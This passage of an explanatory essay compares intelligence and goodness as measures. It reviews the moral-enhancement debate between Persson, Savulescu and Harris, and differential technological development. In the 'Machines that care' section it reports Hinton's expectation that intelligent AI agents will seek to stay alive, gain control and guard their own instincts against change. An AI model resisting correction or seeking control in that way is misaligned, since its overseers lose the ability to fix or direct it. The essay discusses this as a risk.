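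One way to avoid the problem is to report the scores separately. The chairs of an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded that no single number could ever measure a country's health well, and recommended a "dashboard" of indicators. *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, quotes an earlier commission on economic measurement, which compared a single figure to a car meter that added the speed to the remaining fuel. A driver uses speed and fuel level for different decisions, and so needs to see each separately.

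Separate scores also have a drawback. Britain's programme for measuring national well-being has 44 indicators, and the Hot or Cool Institute's *We don’t want to leave the beyond GDP agenda to the experts* says this makes it hard to tell how the country is doing. But two scores are much easier to read than 44, and they let people with different values use the same information. Separate scores are especially useful when one is less reliable than the other. If a model's capability score is accurate to within 0.02 and its goodness score only to within 0.3, an average would hide how uncertain the goodness score is.

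Sometimes no rule is needed because one agent is better in both intelligence and goodness. Otherwise, the employer has to use her own judgment, and seeing two separate scores makes it harder for her to pretend that she only did arithmetic. A single combined score is most useful when she has thousands of applicants to sort and has already decided, for stated reasons, how much dishonesty she would accept in return for skill.

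### Should moral improvement come first?

A rule for combining scores says which agents to prefer, but not which quality a society should try to improve first. Persson and Savulescu took up that question in 2008. They were writing about enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to improve people's minds. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

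1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Science lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cleverer people would speed science up.
3. In a population as large as ours, a few people will want to do such harm unless moral enhancement is widespread.
4. Nobody can yet enhance people's morals enough to prevent this, or will be able to soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement exists.

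They also thought that safe, effective moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone developed it.

The British philosopher John Harris calls the first claim totally implausible. In 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all within minutes. Vaccination programmes have saved far more. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply that such opportunities are rare. Any driver could kill several people by ploughing into a crowd, but most drivers never get the chance to save that many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed and stays up only if nearly all the cards stay in place.

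The same reasoning applies to a society. If it depends on 50 safeguards, an attacker needs just one to fail. If each has a 99 per cent chance of holding through the year, the chance that all of them hold is only $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent.

Persson and Savulescu seem right that one person can do more harm in an afternoon than good. Large-scale good usually takes organisation, as the eradication of smallpox did. But most large-scale harm has also taken organisation, including the crimes of the Nazi officials at Wannsee. Their argument therefore relies heavily on the second claim, that technology is removing the need for organisation faster in doing harm than in preventing it.

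### How much would moral enhancement help?

Harris also doubts that moral enhancement would make anyone safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in 100 million wants to cause a catastrophe. In a world of eight billion, that is 80 people. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 55\%.$$

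If moral enhancement changed the minds of nine in ten of them, the yearly risk would fall to about 8 per cent. That would be a great improvement, but over ten years the risk from the remaining eight people would reach 55 per cent again. Harris is right that reducing malevolence doesn't eliminate the danger, and Persson and Savulescu can accept this. They claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, and they agree that carelessness and incompetence are dangerous too.

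His strongest objection is that if people held back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, they might wait for decades, while others died of diseases that cleverer researchers could have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay could hold up moral enhancement as well. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never recommended waiting, since they need scientific progress to find moral enhancements. They ask why we can't have both, with some of the research going towards moral enhancement. This makes their position easier to accept, but much less a claim that morals should come first.

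### Freedom and reasoning

Harris thinks some forms of moral enhancement would destroy what makes good conduct valuable. He quotes John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what you must, so people who took a drug that made it impossible to steal would deserve no credit for their honesty.

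Persson and Savulescu reply that a thoroughly honest woman today already finds it almost unthinkable to steal from a friend, and nobody considers her unfree. An enhanced person would act for the same reasons she does. *Paradise Lost* may not support Harris's argument much either. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to him, points out that people who are capable of acting well can still benefit from help in resisting temptation.

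The freedom objection is stronger against a device that blocks people's choices. Persson and Savulescu imagined a "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and prevent any decision to do something atrocious. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that people would keep extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the loss of the rest. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris questions whether anything that stops people from choosing for themselves to be good could count as moral enhancement. He may be right that the machine wouldn't count, but a potential murder victim would still have good reason to want it, because it would make the murderer harmless even though it wouldn't make him a better person.

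Harris also argues that much moral improvement comes from thinking. Racism, for example, usually involves false beliefs about other groups, so education and better reasoning can correct it. A drug that dulled hostile feelings might also weaken feelings that morality depends on, such as horror at someone who tortures innocent people. In his view, science and education are the only methods of moral enhancement that have worked so far.

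That is a good reason to value reasoning, but better reasoning would do little to improve people like the slave traders, who already knew what their captives suffered. Persson and Savulescu say that effective moral enhancement needs moral reasoning too. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* goes further and argues that the two kinds of enhancement are not really separate aims, since helping people think well partly means helping them acquire certain moral goods.

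### Speeding up protection

People can also reduce the danger without making anyone morally better. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies where possible and speeding up those that protect against them. A government might fund rapid vaccine production and better detection of new diseases before funding research that would make viruses easier to engineer.

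Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years, protection against it will arrive in fifteen, and each year between the two carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Risk in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 9.6% |
| Both arrive three years sooner | Year 7 | Year 12 | 9.6% |
| Only protection arrives three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 4.0% |
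| Research on both goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 4.9% |

The last row supports Harris's view. If greater intelligence doubled the speed of all research, the dangerous period would begin earlier but last half as long. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays at 2 per cent. If cleverer attackers doubled it to 4 per cent, the total risk would return to about 9.7 per cent and most of the benefit would disappear.

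This policy requires less of human nature than Persson and Savulescu's proposal does, but it is hard to carry out. Researchers often can't tell in advance which technologies will be dangerous, and the same discovery may advance both dangerous and protective technologies. A country that slows its research may also fall behind one that doesn't. The policy works best when a technology is clearly protective, such as a better filter for hospital air. For AI, it would mean learning how to check and correct the conduct of systems before building much more capable ones.

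### Machines that care

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, wants developers to build concern for people into AI systems. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his remarks at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects any intelligent AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doubts that people could dominate such a system, so he wants it to have something like "maternal instincts". He says the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

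Hinton added that most of these caring machines wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. If so, developers would have to get the instinct right at the start, since a machine might protect a faulty version just as firmly.

At the same conference, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A baby has very little agency, since its mother decides what it eats and when it sleeps. Adults might object to a machine that treated them this way, even if they were safe with it.

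Hinton and Li differ partly because Hinton asks what would protect people from machines they could no longer control, while Li asks how people should build and use AI while they are responsible for it. Li's approach gives people more say over their lives, provided they can stay in charge. If they can't, their dignity will depend on whether the machines care about it, so Hinton's plan would have to include respect for people's choices as well as concern for their survival. It would also have to include fairness, because a mother may protect her own child at the expense of other children.

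### Who sets the standard?

Whoever defines goodness for a machine, a drug or an exam gains power over other people. A government that gave out jobs by moral score could count obedience as a virtue and criticism as a fault. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow argues that calling a drug a moral enhancement assumes a disputed account of what it means to act morally. If making people feel friendlier were enough, alcohol and ecstasy would sometimes count as moral enhancements.

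The danger increases with how much the score affects people. A newspaper that rates politicians' honesty can be wrong without doing much damage, because readers can ignore it or buy another paper, whereas nobody could ignore the God Machine. This danger is a reason to use several independent measures, publish their criteria and let people appeal, but not a reason to measure only intelligence. The people who write entrance exams and choose benchmarks have power too, and a society that selects its leaders by ability alone has chosen to ignore their honesty.

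### Meaning well and doing harm

Goodness without ability can also be dangerous. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a single "village idiot" could cause a disaster in a connected world without malice. A kind but incompetent engineer may cause a flood that a selfish but skilled one would have prevented.

Multiplying goodness by intelligence misses this, because it never gives a well-meaning agent a result below zero. We can add a term for mistakes, which become rarer as intelligence rises:

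$$\text{effect} = g \times i - m(1-i)$$

Here $m$ is the harm that mistakes would do if the agent had no intelligence. Suppose $m$ is 0.4 and the engineer's goodness is 0.8. With an intelligence of 0.2, she does more harm than good, with an effect of −0.16, but raising her intelligence to 0.8 makes her effect +0.56.

In this formula, each extra point of intelligence changes the effect by $g + m$, so more intelligence makes things worse only when $g$ is below $-m$, which is −0.4 in this example. A mildly selfish engineer with a goodness of −0.1 would still do less harm if she became cleverer, because making fewer mistakes would outweigh the added harm from her bad aims. With a goodness of −0.5, she would do more harm as she became cleverer. We should be willing to make people more capable in work where honest mistakes can kill, such as surgery or flying a plane, even if we don't fully trust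 their motives. When mistakes do little harm but deliberate misuse could be catastrophic, we should want to know much more about someone's aims before making them more capable.
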